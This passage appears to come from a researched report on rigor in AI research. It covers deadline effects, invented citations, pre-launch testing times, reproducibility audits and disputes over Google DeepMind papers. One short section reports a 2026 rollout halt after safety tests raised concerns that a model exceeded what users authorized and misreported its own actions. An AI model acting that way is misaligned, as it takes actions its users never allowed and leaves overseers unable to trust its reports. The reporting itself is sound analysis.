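Reviewers have deadlines as well. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two separate committees judge some of the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees' scores agreed less and less as late reviews came in. The late reviewers may have been rushed, or the papers that needed them may have been harder to judge. The paper warns against relying on the trend because the estimates are so uncertain.

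Invented references, which AI writing tools sometimes produce, are easier to count because anyone who tries to open the cited paper will find that it doesn't exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. They used software to compare the references with databases of known papers, then checked by hand every paper with an unmatched reference. The table shows how many papers had at least one invented reference.

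| Conference | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAACL | 2 (0.1%) | 35 (1.8%) |
| ACL | 7 (0.3%) | 86 (1.9%) |
| EMNLP | 11 (0.4%) | 154 (3.7%) |
| All three | 20 (0.3%) | 275 (2.6%) |

The true numbers are higher, because the search covered only references that pointed to arXiv or to the field's own archive, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. The two searches used different methods, so the lower rate doesn't mean that NeurIPS authors were more careful.

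The spread of AI writing tools is a more likely reason for the increase in invented references than deadlines, since these conferences had deadlines in 2024 too, when such references were rare. Time pressure may help explain why nobody caught the errors. Sakai and colleagues describe reviewers who have too many papers, sometimes on unfamiliar topics, and who can have their own submissions rejected if they are late with a review, but the study did not test whether those conditions caused the errors. Some authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without inventing anything themselves. An invented reference is weak evidence about whether the experiments in the paper are sound, though it does show that the authors did not check everything they signed.

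One proposed remedy is to accept papers all year, as the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already does. *A Green(er) World for A.I* lists rolling submission and more evenly spaced deadlines among ways to spread out energy use. Any reduction in rushed papers would be a side benefit. The language-processing conferences share a system called ACL Rolling Review, but it takes papers in cycles with fixed dates, so their record can't show whether year-round submission helps. A better test would be to run Sakai's search on a journal with no deadlines and on a conference in the same field and year. Even then, any difference could arise because more patient authors might choose the journal.

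### How long companies test before a launch

An AI company sets its own launch date, whereas Congress and conference organizers set deadlines for other people. The company also decides whether the model is ready, so it can postpone the launch whenever testing turns up a problem, but it may not want to because a rival might launch first.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The two periods may not be comparable, since GPT-4's testers could have spent part of theirs working out what to test. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

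OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can make a short testing period more effective. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 sessions with a model, a team that runs 200 sessions a day by hand has a 45% chance of seeing it within three days and a more than 99% chance within a month. A program that runs 5,000 sessions a day would almost certainly trigger it within three days. For faults like this one, outsiders can learn very little from the number of days spent testing, and a company could answer its critics by publishing the number and kind of tests it ran.

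Speed helps much less when the tests leave out the situation that causes the fault, or when the program can't detect a fault that a person would. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict what they will do together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A company could run millions of single-agent sessions and learn nothing about this. Somebody has to think of the test first, and outside evaluators with different ideas are most useful for that. A short testing window also hurts them most, because they start with an unfamiliar model and may need days to get their tools working.

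A short window makes testers less likely to find a fault, but it doesn't prove that they missed one. In the example above, the team with three days would miss the fault 55% of the time, but if the model had no such fault, the team would give it the same clean report after three days as after a month. To show that haste did damage, critics need a fault that came to light after launch and a reason to think that a few more weeks of testing would have exposed it.

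Carpenter could study the effect of deadlines because the FDA records its approval dates and publishes its later warnings and withdrawals. A similar study of AI would need each model's testing time and a consistent count of the serious faults that people found afterward. It would run into the same difficulty as the December study, since a popular model has more users to find its faults. Companies would also have to state their testing times, and some system cards come out late or not at all. Outside evaluators could supply some of the dates if their agreements let them publish.

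### Launches that waited

Companies do sometimes postpone a launch. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed a model with publicly downloadable weights, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it in early August. The case for waiting was unusually strong because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, unlike one that runs only on its own servers.

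In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model after it fell short in safety tests. The concerns were whether the model stayed within what its user had authorized and accurately reported what it had done. Baronchelli thought it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

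Other experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre welcomed the halt but did not want to depend on the company to make such decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place, and asked for evidence that any improvement held up outside those tests. Getting that evidence requires new tests and more time, so a company that sets a new launch date before writing them puts its testers under the same pressure again.

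The halt is good evidence that testing at OpenAI could stop a launch, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. Outsiders hear about a postponement mainly when a company has already announced the product or chooses to explain the delay. A company may move an internal date by two weeks to finish its tests and tell nobody, or keep the date and drop the tests.

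## Reproducibility audits of machine-learning papers

Acceptance rates and invented references are only indirect signs of rigor. Researchers can test rigor more directly by trying to reproduce the results of a set of published papers. They call this a reproducibility audit, but they use the term for three different measurements.

In the least demanding kind of audit, auditors check whether the authors shared their code, data and settings, without running anything. In a reproduction audit, they run the authors' code on the authors' data and compare the output with the paper. In a replication audit, they write their own program from the paper's description instead of using the authors' code. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, recommend distinguishing reproduction from replication, but found that researchers use the terms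 interchangeably.

A paper can pass one audit and fail another. Suppose a program accidentally trains a model on its own test questions. Anyone who runs the program will get the published score, so the paper passes a reproduction audit. But the paper describes the training and test questions as separate, so someone who writes a new program from that description will get a lower score. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that rerunning the same code on the same data is likely to give the same result even if that result is wrong.

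### One researcher's attempt at 255 papers

Edward Raff of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton did most of the work for the best-known replication audit. He was building a library of machine-learning methods, and from 2012 to 2017 he kept notes on the papers he tried to implement. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyzes 255 of those papers, published between 1984 and 2017. It excludes any paper whose code he had seen before he got his own version working.

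Raff counted an attempt as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. For very large speedups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a measured speedup of 300 times would confirm a claimed speedup of 700 times. When a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. If none of these rules fit, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

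By these fairly generous standards, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The table shows how his success rate varied with some of the 26 features he recorded.

| Feature of the paper | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Stated its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) / did not | 72% / 38% |
| Mainly experimental / mainly theoretical | 83% / 37% |
| Authors answered his email / did not | 85% / 4% |
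| Authors had released code / had not | 68% / 59% |
| Needed a graphics processor / needed a computing cluster | 83% / 0% |

The difference for released code could easily be due to chance. The difference for email replies is very large, but Raff emailed authors about only 50 papers, often because he was stuck. Authors who replied may have supplied a missing detail, or they may have been more careful. He also suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

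Readability was the strongest predictor of reproducibility. Raff succeeded with all 45 of the most readable papers and only 14 of the 75 least readable. But he measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had implemented all of it. The finding is therefore partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will usually need more readings.

Raff found no trend in reproducibility by year of publication. He remarks that either there is no reproducibility crisis or one has been going on for decades. His sample can't settle this for the field as a whole, because he chose papers that interested him and some described well-known methods that lecture notes also explained. Another programmer might have failed to reproduce different papers.

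The result for clusters matters most for companies, which train their largest models on clusters of linked computers. Raff had access to a cluster but failed to replicate any of the ten papers that needed one. If those papers had been as easy to replicate as the rest, the chance of failing on all ten would have been about 1 in 24,000. He suspected that cluster software was immature or that the papers left out important details about how the machines were organized. However, ten papers from before 2018, all tried by the same person, are weak evidence about today's large models.

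Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he recalls unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings. He rarely suspected that a result was false. He did not test whether company papers were harder to replicate than university ones.

### What authors share

Around the same time, Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo checked whether 400 papers from two AI conferences, held between 2013 and 2016, gave the information a reader would need to repeat the work. This included the program, the hardware, the software versions and the setup of the experiments. Raff quotes a reproducibility rate of 26% from their study, much lower than his own 63.5%. The two figures don't conflict, because Gundersen and Kjensmo calculated theirs from what the papers documented, without trying to repeat the experiments.

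Sharing of code and data also varies widely by field. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) examined over 300 papers, about 100 of them on health. About 13% of the health papers released code, compared with 37% in computer vision and 50% in language processing. About half of the health papers used public data, compared with over 90% in the other two fields. Privacy explains much of the difference in data, since hospitals can't post patient records, but it is a weaker reason for withholding code. The health papers did better on one measure of rigor, with about 38% reporting how much their results varied between runs or samples, compared with 17% in computer vision.

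Sharing code and data seems to help a great deal when auditors use them. In a study published in 2025, Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat highly cited AI studies. They succeeded with 6 of the 7 studies that had shared both code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 that had shared only data (33%). With so few studies, the true rates could plausibly be 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, respectively.

This result is consistent with Raff's finding that released code made no clear difference, because Raff never opened the code. Together, the two studies suggest that code helps people who run it, and that authors who release code don't necessarily write clearer papers.

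Code sharing has become much more common since these early audits. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers with experiments, the proportion that linked to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Using the rates of 86% and 33%, they estimate that 64% of papers in 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. The rise in sharing is well established, but the reproducibility estimates depend on those 22 studies.

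Four of the five conferences also introduced checklists on which authors report what they have documented, and the fifth invited an optional statement. Coakley and his colleagues expected documentation to improve faster afterward, but it did in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The test may be a little harsh, because sharing can't keep accelerating once most authors already do it. A checklist is a much weaker requirement than the medical editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials.

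### Company and university papers

Companies have a reason to withhold code, since competitors could use it. Several comparisons have found that companies share code less often than universities do.

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) sampled 100 language-processing papers from EMNLP 2022 and found that 75% of industry papers had public code, compared with 94% of academic ones. In computer graphics, *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found code or a working program for 31% of papers that involved industry and 45% of purely academic ones. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that industry teams in healthcare AI shared code slightly less often than academic or mixed teams.

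*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) estimated the largest gap. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, the odds of releasing code were 22% as high for papers written entirely by company authors as for those written entirely by academics. If 80% of the academic papers released code, about 47% of the company papers would have done so. This estimate is very imprecise, and the company figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 78%.

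Publication year can't explain the EMNLP gap, because all the papers came from one year, and the NeurIPS estimate adjusts for year. Research topic could explain more. In computer graphics, the share of papers with code ranged from 17% for work on fabrication to 58% for work on images, so a gap of 14 points could arise if companies mostly worked on topics where few researchers share code.

None of these figures adjusts for computing cost. But posting code costs little even if the model was expensive to train, so cost probably explains less of the gap in sharing than secrecy does. Cost would matter much more in a comparison of reproduction rates, because outsiders may not be able to afford to run the experiment even if they have the code.

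Coakley's much larger study found no overall difference between papers with a company author and purely academic papers. It compared them on seven kinds of documentation, at five conferences over 11 years. Company papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a split that could be due to chance.

This is compatible with the smaller studies. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as industry work if at least one author had a company affiliation, so that group could include mostly academic teams. They also counted which group did better, but not the size of the difference. Academic papers still led in most of the code comparisons, while company papers more often led on items such as how the researchers split their data for training and testing.

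Company papers have done better overall since 2018, while their share of conference papers has fallen from its peak. The researchers suspect that the remaining company papers are essentially academic research, whose code no longer gives the company an advantage. If so, the improvement partly reflects which work companies choose to publish.

All of these comparisons measure what authors shared. None of them shows whether company results are harder to reproduce, or more often wrong.

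### How withheld code lowers a score

A lower audit score does not mean that a company's results are less true. In a hypothetical case, a university and a company each publish 100 papers, and 90 in each group report a result that the method really achieves. The university shares all its code and the company shares none, so an audit that counts shared code would give the company a lower score even though its papers are just as accurate.

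Suppose auditors can confirm 90% of correct results when they have the code and 30% when they don't, which is close to what Gundersen's team found. For simplicity, suppose also that they never confirm a wrong result.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 90 | 90 |
| Results the auditors confirm | 81 | 27 |
| Results they fail to confirm | 19 | 73 |
| Wrong results among the failures | 10 of 19 (53%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |

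The company's audit score is a third of the university's, although its papers are just as accurate. Before the audit, any paper had a 10% chance of being wrong. A failed attempt to reproduce a paper raises that chance to 53% for a university paper but only to 14% for a company paper, because auditors without code usually fail even when the paper is right.

The audit is still fair to the company's credibility. Outsiders have good evidence for 81 of the university's results but only 27 of the company's, and they can't tell which of the company's other 73 are right. The example assumes that the company withholds code regardless of how good the result is. If it withheld code mainly for results it doubted, a refusal to share code would be a reason to doubt the result.

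### Audits by AI agents

Replication used to be slow. Raff spent four and a half years, on and off, replicating one paper. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for reproductions of published work, accepted 16 papers for this year's NeurIPS. AI agents now check far more papers than that.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to each reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to inspect the code behind another sample of 100. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026 and completed 105 reproduction attempts, according to the Chinese article *OpenAI Researcher: We No Longer Read Papers*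 (Huxiu, 2026).

The largest audit was a public challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers, according to a summary of a blog post by Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

| Audit | What a paper needed to pass | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | An agent reproduces one central result | 41% with code, data and trained model; 27% without the trained model; 15% without code (best agent in each group) |
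| SAI | Agents reproduce over 80% of its claims | 8% |
| Hugging Face challenge | Full reproduction | 12% |
| Iversen and colleagues | The shared code covers every result that the agent traced | 8% |

The low figures partly reflect strict standards. In SAI's audit, at least 40% of the claims passed in 34 of the 105 papers (32%), four times as many papers as at the 80% threshold. In the Hugging Face challenge, 51% of papers had at least one confirmed claim. Iversen and colleagues found some code for 87% of papers, but counting links is a poor measure of whether the code is complete.

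The agents' own mistakes also lower the figures. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The researchers had confirmed that the materials existed, but a skilled person might still have been unable to reproduce the result. None of the four agents was among the strongest models of 2026, so repeating the study with better ones would help show whether failures come from the papers or the agents.

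Agents can also disagree. In the Hugging Face challenge, 23% of papers had at least one claim that an agent had refuted or disputed, but 242 papers got conflicting results from different teams. A participant who reviewed the records reported in a Hugging Face post that the same AI judge had marked 405 claims both true and false. In one case, a team found that a mathematical claim failed at the largest value it covered, while another team had tested only smaller values.

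Specific findings that a person can check are more trustworthy than overall verdicts. Iversen and colleagues' agent reported 609 mismatches between papers and their code, and gave the exact location of each. Eleven researchers checked 120 of them and judged 1.7% incorrect. Many problems may be easy to fix. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 36 papers in which authors were sent 20 issues, 15 of which were recommended for closure after a later check.

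These audits cover little of the research that companies publicize most. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed private data, paid access to a model, or more than 96 hours on a high-end H100 processor. SAI found a full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900 per paper, and over $100,000 for 17 papers. All four audits drew on conference papers, so they left out many of the reports that companies publish on launch day.

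Companies can also make other people's papers harder to reproduce. SAI found that some papers depended on public models that were no longer online, so authors could not keep their experiments repeatable even by sharing all their own code.

### Testing the effect of publicity

None of the audits cited here relates reproducibility to press coverage or to how close to a product launch a paper was published. The closest evidence is about citations. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reanalyzed the papers in Raff's audit and found that those he had replicated, and those with public code, received more citations. In the computer graphics audit, 2014 papers that shared code had a median of 67 citations, compared with 43 for the others. Researchers may reward openness, or stronger teams may both share more and attract more readers. Neither study shows how journalists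 or customers respond to reproducibility or shared code.

A study of launch timing could compare papers from the same company, so that policy differences between companies would not distort the result. Researchers would collect several years of conference papers, preprints and technical reports. For each one, they would record the number of days between its release and a product launch, whether the company promoted it, and how many news stories covered it in the first week. They would choose one central claim from each paper before anyone tried to reproduce it.

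Auditors who did not know which papers had received publicity would then record whether the materials were available, whether the original code reproduced the reported result, and whether a new implementation reproduced it. They would keep separate counts of papers that failed and papers that nobody could try to reproduce, since the invented example shows how misleading a combined score can be. The analysis would adjust for field, year and the amount of computing required.

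If 60% of ordinary papers and 45% of launch-day papers were reproducible, the study would need about 170 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At SAI's median cost, that would be about $3 million, and the most expensive papers would raise the total. In a cheaper version, agents could compare papers with their code, as Iversen and colleagues did, and people could check the findings. But this version would miss every launch-day report released without code, which may be most of them.

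## Re-analyses of prominent company papers

Unlike in an audit of conference papers, specialists may spend months on a single company paper if it appears in Nature and makes the television news, and the company usually answers them in public. Four peer-reviewed papers from Google and its AI lab DeepMind drew this kind of scrutiny. They covered breast-cancer screening (2020), chip design (2021), new materials (2023) and the structures of biological molecules (2024).

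These four disputed papers can't show how often prominent company papers fail. They are well known because people disputed them, and nobody has re-analyzed a random sample of company papers in leading journals. They could be four out of ten or four out of several hundred. The four papers are more useful for showing what outsiders needed to test a claim and how long they waited for it.

### Breast-cancer screening

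On January 1, 2020, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues) reported that Google's system read mammograms more accurately than radiologists. It produced fewer false alarms (by 5.7 percentage points in American data and 1.2 in British data) and missed fewer cancers (by 9.4 and 2.7 points). The BBC, CBC and CNBC all ran stories, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a press release from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the paper's leading critic works.

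Google published a long description of its methods with the paper, but not the training code or a working model. A month later, more than 20 researchers sent Nature an objection, which the journal published that October. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) objected that nobody could check the work for errors, but did not claim to have found one.

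The system combined three neural networks, and the critics listed the training settings needed to rebuild them, such as how fast and how long each network learned. The paper omitted eight of the 16 settings that applied and left one unclear. It also omitted the settings for the random changes made to the training images, which can considerably affect a model's accuracy. The critics wrote that withholding so much had turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

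Google's researchers replied in the same issue. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum and pointed out that any researcher could apply for the British images, which another group had already used in a published study. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share them. The researchers said much of the code was already public and most of the rest only moved data around Google's own computers. They refused to release the model because regulators might treat it as a medical device, because it might leak information about patients, and because developing medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture".

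The reply dealt well with the settings and the British data, and its reasons for not posting the model publicly are reasonable. But the critics had suggested more modest steps. Google could have published the system's prediction for each image alongside the correct answer, so that others could redo the statistics, or let a few independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis. Google responded to these suggestions only with a general appeal for caution with anything derived from patient data.

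The paper remains published, with its addendum. Google kept the system for commercial use and licensed it in 2022 to iCAD, a maker of screening software. The published exchange therefore improved the description of the method but did not give outsiders a way to test the original accuracy figures.

### AlphaChip

Engineers designing a computer chip have to arrange large blocks of memory and other circuits so that the wires between them are short and the chip runs fast. In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in Nature that their AI method could do this in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Google had already used it to design its own AI chips.

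The paper came out without code. Google released part of the code in January 2022, but the chip designs it had used for training and testing remained private. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Kahng and Chung-Kuan Cheng of the University of California, San Diego, then spent about a year rebuilding the method with their students, while in contact with Google. Kahng was an unlikely critic, since he had written the friendly commentary that Nature published alongside the original paper.

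In early 2023 his group reported that human experts and simulated annealing usually produced better layouts than Google's method. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse. The group also pointed out that Google's method began with a preliminary layout from commercial design software, which the Nature paper had not mentioned, according to Slashdot's *Google's Claims of Super-Human AI Chip Layout Back Under the Microscope*. If that layout was already good, the AI may deserve less of the credit. Google's researchers answered that human designers need the same preliminary step.

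*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) mainly objects that Kahng's group did not test the method as published. It says the group skipped pre-training, in which the program practices on other chips before it sees the one it has to lay out. The group also used about a twentieth as many processes to collect practice data, and half as many graphics processors, as the original study.

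This is a serious objection, because a method that learns from earlier chip designs should be tested after it has done so. But Google had trained its program on its own private designs and did not release a pre-trained version until September 2024, a year and a half after the comparison. Kahng's group could have pre-trained the program on public designs, as Goldie and her colleagues think they should have, but a poor result would then have led to a dispute over the choice of designs. The 2023 comparison is good evidence that Google's released code did not reliably beat older methods when trained from scratch, but much weaker evidence about the version Google used internally.

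Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer at Google, had earlier written a paper disputing the result, which Google declined to publish. Google fired him in 2022. The company said it had cause, while his supporters said he was fired for trying to publish the paper. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that the leaked draft of Chatterjee's paper agreed with the San Diego results. In both, an academic tool called RePlAce outperformed Google's method by 30 to 35%. Cheng and Kahng had helped develop RePlAce, so they, like Google, had a stake in the comparison.

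In September 2023, Nature attached a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. It also retracted Kahng's commentary. A year later, the journal removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers, who say the journal's second review supported them. On the same day, Google released the pre-trained model and named the method AlphaChip, as described in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

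The two sides still disagree. Google DeepMind says the method has designed layouts for chips in use around the world. That is evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show that the method beats the alternatives, because nobody outside Google can see what those would have produced. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, credits their method with cutting this stage of design from months to hours in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. A fair test would be reasonably easy to arrange. Both sides could agree beforehand on a set of public chip designs, the practice designs, the computing budget and the competing tools, and then compare the finished chips.

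### GNoME and the A-Lab

GNoME is a Google DeepMind system for predicting new crystals. It proposes variations on known crystals, uses a neural network to estimate which are stable, checks the promising ones with physics calculations and learns from the results. On November 29, 2023, DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 predicted to be stable, in a Nature paper and a blog post, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023).

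Nature published a second paper the same day, by a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that included two DeepMind researchers. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, in which AI planned experiments and robots carried them out. It reported that the lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Berkeley Lab (2023) promoted both papers in one press release, and DeepMind's post presented the A-Lab as a demonstration of what the company's predictions could do.

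The A-Lab team picked its targets from the Materials Project, an older public database, and used DeepMind's data only as a cross-check. Even a flawless A-Lab result would therefore have revealed little about the 380,000 crystals on DeepMind's list, though readers could easily have taken the second paper as a test of the first.

#### How new the crystals were

DeepMind released the predicted structures at once, so chemists could examine them. In April 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri published the first detailed re-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They looked through 250 entries in one public list and ten chosen at random from the full set of 384,870, and found a closely related known structure for each of the ten.

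Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the full list had truly new structures, a sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of including none. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence that most of the list is derivative, but the list could still contain tens of thousands of exceptions, and Cheetham and Seshadri expected some.

They also identified a more general problem, which is that the physics calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where every atom has a fixed place in the crystal. At the temperatures chemists use to make most of these compounds, similar elements tend to swap places at random. One GNoME entry puts terbium and samarium, two nearly interchangeable metals, in separate positions. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix, forming a variant of a known type of compound. Another 41,667 entries, about 11% of the list, contain one of six radioactive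 elements that would make them impractical for most uses.

Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the underlying approach was sound. They objected to the paper's description of its results as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In their view, a compound becomes a material when it has a use, and DeepMind had published a list of proposed compounds. Because the phrase comes from the Nature paper itself, the Cardiff method of comparing press releases with papers would not have counted it as an exaggeration.

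DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*). It said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted compounds, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The independently made compounds support the predictions, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other predicted compounds chemists tried and failed to make.

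Much of the dispute is over what "new" means. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas of compounds that experimenters have reported since 1980. None of the formulas matched, and only 3.6% of the entries used the same set of elements as a known compound, but 77% combined their elements in familiar proportions. DeepMind counted new formulas, which almost everything on the list has. The chemists were looking for new structures, and much of the list is structurally familiar.

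The mixing problem also appears to be common. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to identify GNoME structures that a lab could probably make. Of the 55,619 with four elements, 39,067 (70%) contained at least three metals, including two close enough in size that they might mix.

#### What the A-Lab made

Critics challenged the A-Lab paper sooner. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted objections on X soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University contacted him, and with several colleagues they posted a full re-analysis on January 8, 2024, six weeks after the original paper. *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 reported products, including two that the Berkeley team had finished by hand, and concluded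 that none was new.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered from a powder produce a pattern of peaks, and software works out which crystals could have made it. The critics found that the software did this poorly. They also argued that two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which elements share positions, and that the team had mistaken these for the new, perfectly ordered compounds it was trying to make. A peer-reviewed version of the critique, by Leeman and colleagues, later appeared in PRX Energy.

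Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to Palgrave's first posts in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data and maintained that the lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better analysis, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous lab could achieve. This is a fair defense of the lab's automation, but it doesn't answer the objection that the compounds were already known.

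Nature published a correction on January 19, 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. The *Author Correction* says that "novel" meant new to the team's prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones. A new manual analysis, which Nature sent to reviewers, lowered the count to 36 of 57. Four identifications were inconclusive, and the team removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake.

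The corrected count of 36 compounds makes the paper and its critics look further apart than they are. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and says that earlier researchers had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The robot could therefore have made all 36 compounds without discovering anything, which is close to what the critics said in 2024. The copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, still has a summary line stating that the lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

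In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test of computer predictions, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were new to the scientific literature. Ten came out disordered. The targets did not come from GNoME's own list, so the 9% success rate doesn't apply directly to that list.

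The success rate also depends heavily on which compounds chemists try to make. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. This supports Cheetham's complaint to 404 Media that the general method probably works but should focus on particular needs.

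### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on May 8, 2024. An earlier version predicted the shapes of proteins. The new one also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind said it was at least 50% more accurate than existing methods for those interactions.

Scientists could try AlphaFold 3 on a free website, but only for non-commercial work and, at first, for ten predictions a day. The site offered only a short list of small molecules, so researchers could not test the model on new drug candidates, the use that had attracted the most interest. The paper included a step-by-step outline of the program instead of its code, although Nature normally expects authors to share the code readers need to check a paper's main claims.

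More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal. They included Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who had reviewed the paper and said he had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code and the trained model for academic use within six months.

Nature defended its decision in an editorial. Companies pay for much of the world's research and don't have to publish it in journals, and the editors thought it better to make an exception for some of that work than to lose it. They also mentioned the risk that others could misuse powerful biological tools. DeepMind gave way to the protest in less than a week, which weakens the first argument, because Nature might have been able to get the same promise before accepting the paper.

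DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on November 11, 2024, and began giving the trained model to academics who applied for it. By then several groups, including the start-up Chai Discovery, had built their own versions from the published description. This shows that the description was fairly complete, but only teams with plenty of money and computing power could use it to rebuild the model.

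AlphaFold 3's main claim held up. Once outsiders could run the model on their own molecules, they found it among the most accurate tools available for many kinds of interaction, and biologists and drug researchers now use it widely. It does less well with drugs and binding sites that differ from those in its training data, a weakness that was hard to study with the website's short list of molecules. Although the paper was largely accurate about the model, its critics were right that nobody could check it independently, and this remained so for six months.

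DeepMind's group has not routinely released its work openly since then. The headline of *'An AlphaFold 4'* calls a newer system from the drug-discovery spin-off "exclusive".

### Time from publicity to testing

The table measures the delays from each paper's publication in Nature and treats the two materials papers separately. AlphaChip's delays would be about 14 months longer if measured from its preprint, which Google posted in April 2020.

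| Paper | When outsiders got usable materials | First substantive criticism | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Missing settings after 9 months; no model or training code | 2 months | Nobody could check it |
| AlphaChip | Part of the code after 7 months; pre-trained model after 39 months | 20 months | Older methods did better |
| GNoME | Predicted structures on the day | 4 months | Few of the crystals were really new |
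| A-Lab | X-ray data on the day | 6 weeks | None of the compounds was new |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and model after 6 months | Under 2 weeks | Nobody could check it |

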